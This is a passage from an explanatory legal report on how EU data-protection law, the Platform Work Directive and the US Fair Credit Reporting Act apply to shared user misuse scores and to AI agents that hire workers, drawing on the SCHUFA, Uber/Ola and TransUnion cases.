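A company might try to avoid Article 22 by producing scores and leaving the decisions to others. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions. The dispute began after a bank refused a loan to a woman with a poor SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but withheld the details as a trade secret.

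In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also noted that the reading proposed by SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, would leave a gap. SCHUFA would owe the loan applicant no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the score worked.

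The judgment concerned credit, but its reasoning could also apply to a shared user score. If one AI company shares misuse scores and others automatically refuse anyone below 3.0, the first company may be the one making the decisions under Article 22. A human reviewer at the other companies would make little difference if she almost always followed the score. The CJEU didn't specify how often a recipient must follow a score to "draw strongly" on it.

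People also have a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In 2025, the CJEU considered the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month, and held that a bare formula is not a sufficient explanation. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information. A user who asks why an agent flagged her would therefore need to be told which data affected her score and how, which may be hard to explain if a language model produced the score.

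Article 22 may change. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) warned that a Commission proposal would turn it from a ban with limited exceptions into a weaker rule. A draft compromise between member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

### What drivers learned from Uber and Ola

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and its competitor Ola. Most of the drivers worked in Britain, but the companies ran their European businesses from the Netherlands. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated their average ratings.

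The court treated several of these processes, including the rating of drivers, as automated decisions with significant effects. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Uber had to explain how it used drivers' data and profiles to allocate rides and set pay. Ola had to disclose how it used drivers' earnings profiles and its "fraud probability scores". These scores resemble the misuse score an AI agent might give its users, since both estimate from past behaviour how likely someone is to cheat.

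Ratings also contain information about the passengers who gave them. In an earlier ruling, a Dutch court therefore required Ola to anonymise passengers' ratings before giving them to drivers, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions.

In one of the cases, Uber had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic because Uber had not shown what the reviewers were qualified to judge. WageIndicator notes that there had been no personal contact with the drivers. *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, treats the ruling as guidance on what human involvement has to include. By that standard, an operator could not satisfy Article 22 by having someone approve a thousand flags a day.

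Enforcing the rulings took longer. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with a ruling in a case about two dismissed drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had refused to let Uber withhold relevant explanations as trade secrets.

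*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems. The fine is more than a thousand times the 2023 penalty, so it is much more likely to matter to a company of Uber's size.

### New rules for platform workers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is more specific than the GDPR about software that manages workers. Its main rules on such software also protect self-employed people, so a driver can ask about her ratings without first proving that she is an employee.

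A platform has to tell workers what its automated systems monitor, including customers' evaluations of them. It must also explain the main factors in automated decisions and how much each one matters. Workers can take their data, including ratings and reviews, with them when they leave. A courier with 2,000 good ratings could show them to another platform, though the directive doesn't oblige the new platform to give them any weight.

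Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, read private conversations, or collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. An AI agent that scored couriers on how cheerful they sounded would probably break the rule on emotional data.

Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, or make any other decision that harms the worker as much. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can also ask for an explanation of other automated decisions and a review of significant ones. The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks and correct a decision that violated the worker's rights, or pay compensation if it cannot. Platforms must also evaluate how their automated systems affect workers at least every two years.

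These rights depend on national laws, which member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026. Only four of the 27 did so on time, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026), published the next day. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only three states, leaving out Lithuania.

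A worker in a state that is late in putting the directive into national law generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. She can still rely on the GDPR, which applies throughout the EU without national legislation, but it doesn't set a two-week deadline for a review.

### When an AI agent does the hiring

It is unclear whether the directive protects someone who takes a job from an AI agent on a site like RentAHuman. The directive covers work in the EU that a digital labour platform organises under a contract between the worker and the platform or an intermediary, but only if the platform uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. It doesn't cover sites that only display advertisements from workers and customers.

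RentAHuman holds the payment while the agent checks the worker's proof, so a court could reasonably decide that it organises the work rather than just displaying advertisements. But RentAHuman could reply that the customer's agent chooses the worker, sets the task and judges the result, and that the worker's contract is with the customer. The directive was written for companies like Uber, which run both the marketplace and the software that manages workers.

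Even if the directive applies, its duties fall on the platform. If a customer's agent rejects a photograph and withholds €20, the platform may not know why. The worker's right to an explanation would then depend on whether the platform is responsible for software that someone else runs on its site. A platform could prepare by requiring agents to record their reasons for every rejection and low rating.

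If an agent finds a photographer's website and hires her by email, no platform organises the work, so the directive doesn't apply. The GDPR might still give her rights against a business that ran the agent. The agent itself can't owe her anything. JURIST points out that an AI agent has no legal identity, so the contract has to be with the developer, the account owner or the platform. The commentary adds that very precise instructions strengthen a worker's claim to be an employee, and an agent may specify a task down to the angle of the photograph.

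### Shared scores in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22 or the ban on social scoring. The federal law most likely to apply to shared user scores is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, which covers more than credit.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a consumer report is information from a consumer reporting agency about someone's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. It must serve, at least in part, to help decide whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or certain other transactions. Such an agency is an organisation that regularly assembles or evaluates this information for others, for a fee or as a non-profit cooperative.

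A company that reports only its own dealings with a customer is outside this definition. An AI provider can therefore keep a record of a user's attempted fraud, and even tell another company about it, without producing a consumer report. But if several providers set up a joint register that collects their reports and sends each of them a combined score, the register looks much more like a consumer reporting agency, even if it makes no profit.

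Companies that advise shops on whether to accept a customer's cheque are a useful precedent. The Federal Trade Commission treats them as consumer reporting agencies, and in 2014 one of them, TeleCheck, agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle charges that it had mishandled consumers' disputes. Like the shops, AI providers would rely on a shared judgment to decide whether to deal with a stranger. But it is unsettled whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers chatbot accounts, especially free ones.

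If the law did apply, a user turned away because of the score would have a right to know which agency supplied it. She could see her file and dispute errors, which the agency would normally have to investigate within 30 days. The agency would also need reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". In the earlier example of a million users, 91% of the users the AI judge flagged were innocent. An agency that reported them all as misusers would have trouble meeting that standard.

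Users might still struggle to sue over a false flag that nobody else had seen. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had marked people as possible matches for a government list of suspected terrorists and other criminals because their names resembled names on the list. The agency had sent reports on only 1,853 of the 8,185 people in the lawsuit to other businesses during the period at issue. The Supreme Court let only those 1,853 people seek damages in federal court over the inaccurate alerts, holding that a false flag that stayed in the company's files was not enough.

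Regulators can sometimes act where individuals can't. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of unfair practices because its face-recognition system had wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters. The company agreed not to use such technology for surveillance for five years. The FTC could bring a similar case against a company that carelessly flags users for misuse, but a settlement doesn't establish that other companies' systems are illegal.

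The law is also unsettled for scores that affect workers. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal regulator, advised that the FCRA can cover algorithmic scores that outside companies sell to employers. It withdrew the advice in May 2025. The FCRA still covers reports used for employment, but courts may disagree about whether that includes reports on independent contractors, who do most platform work.

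California's rules are clearer on this point. From January 2027, larger businesses must notify people if they use automated technology in place of human judgment for certain important decisions. They must also explain the decisions on request and often let people opt out. The rules cover decisions about employment and independent contracting, but not about access to a shopping agent or chatbot. If an agent refused to hire a Californian photographer because of her score, she could therefore have more rights than a customer the agent refused to serve.
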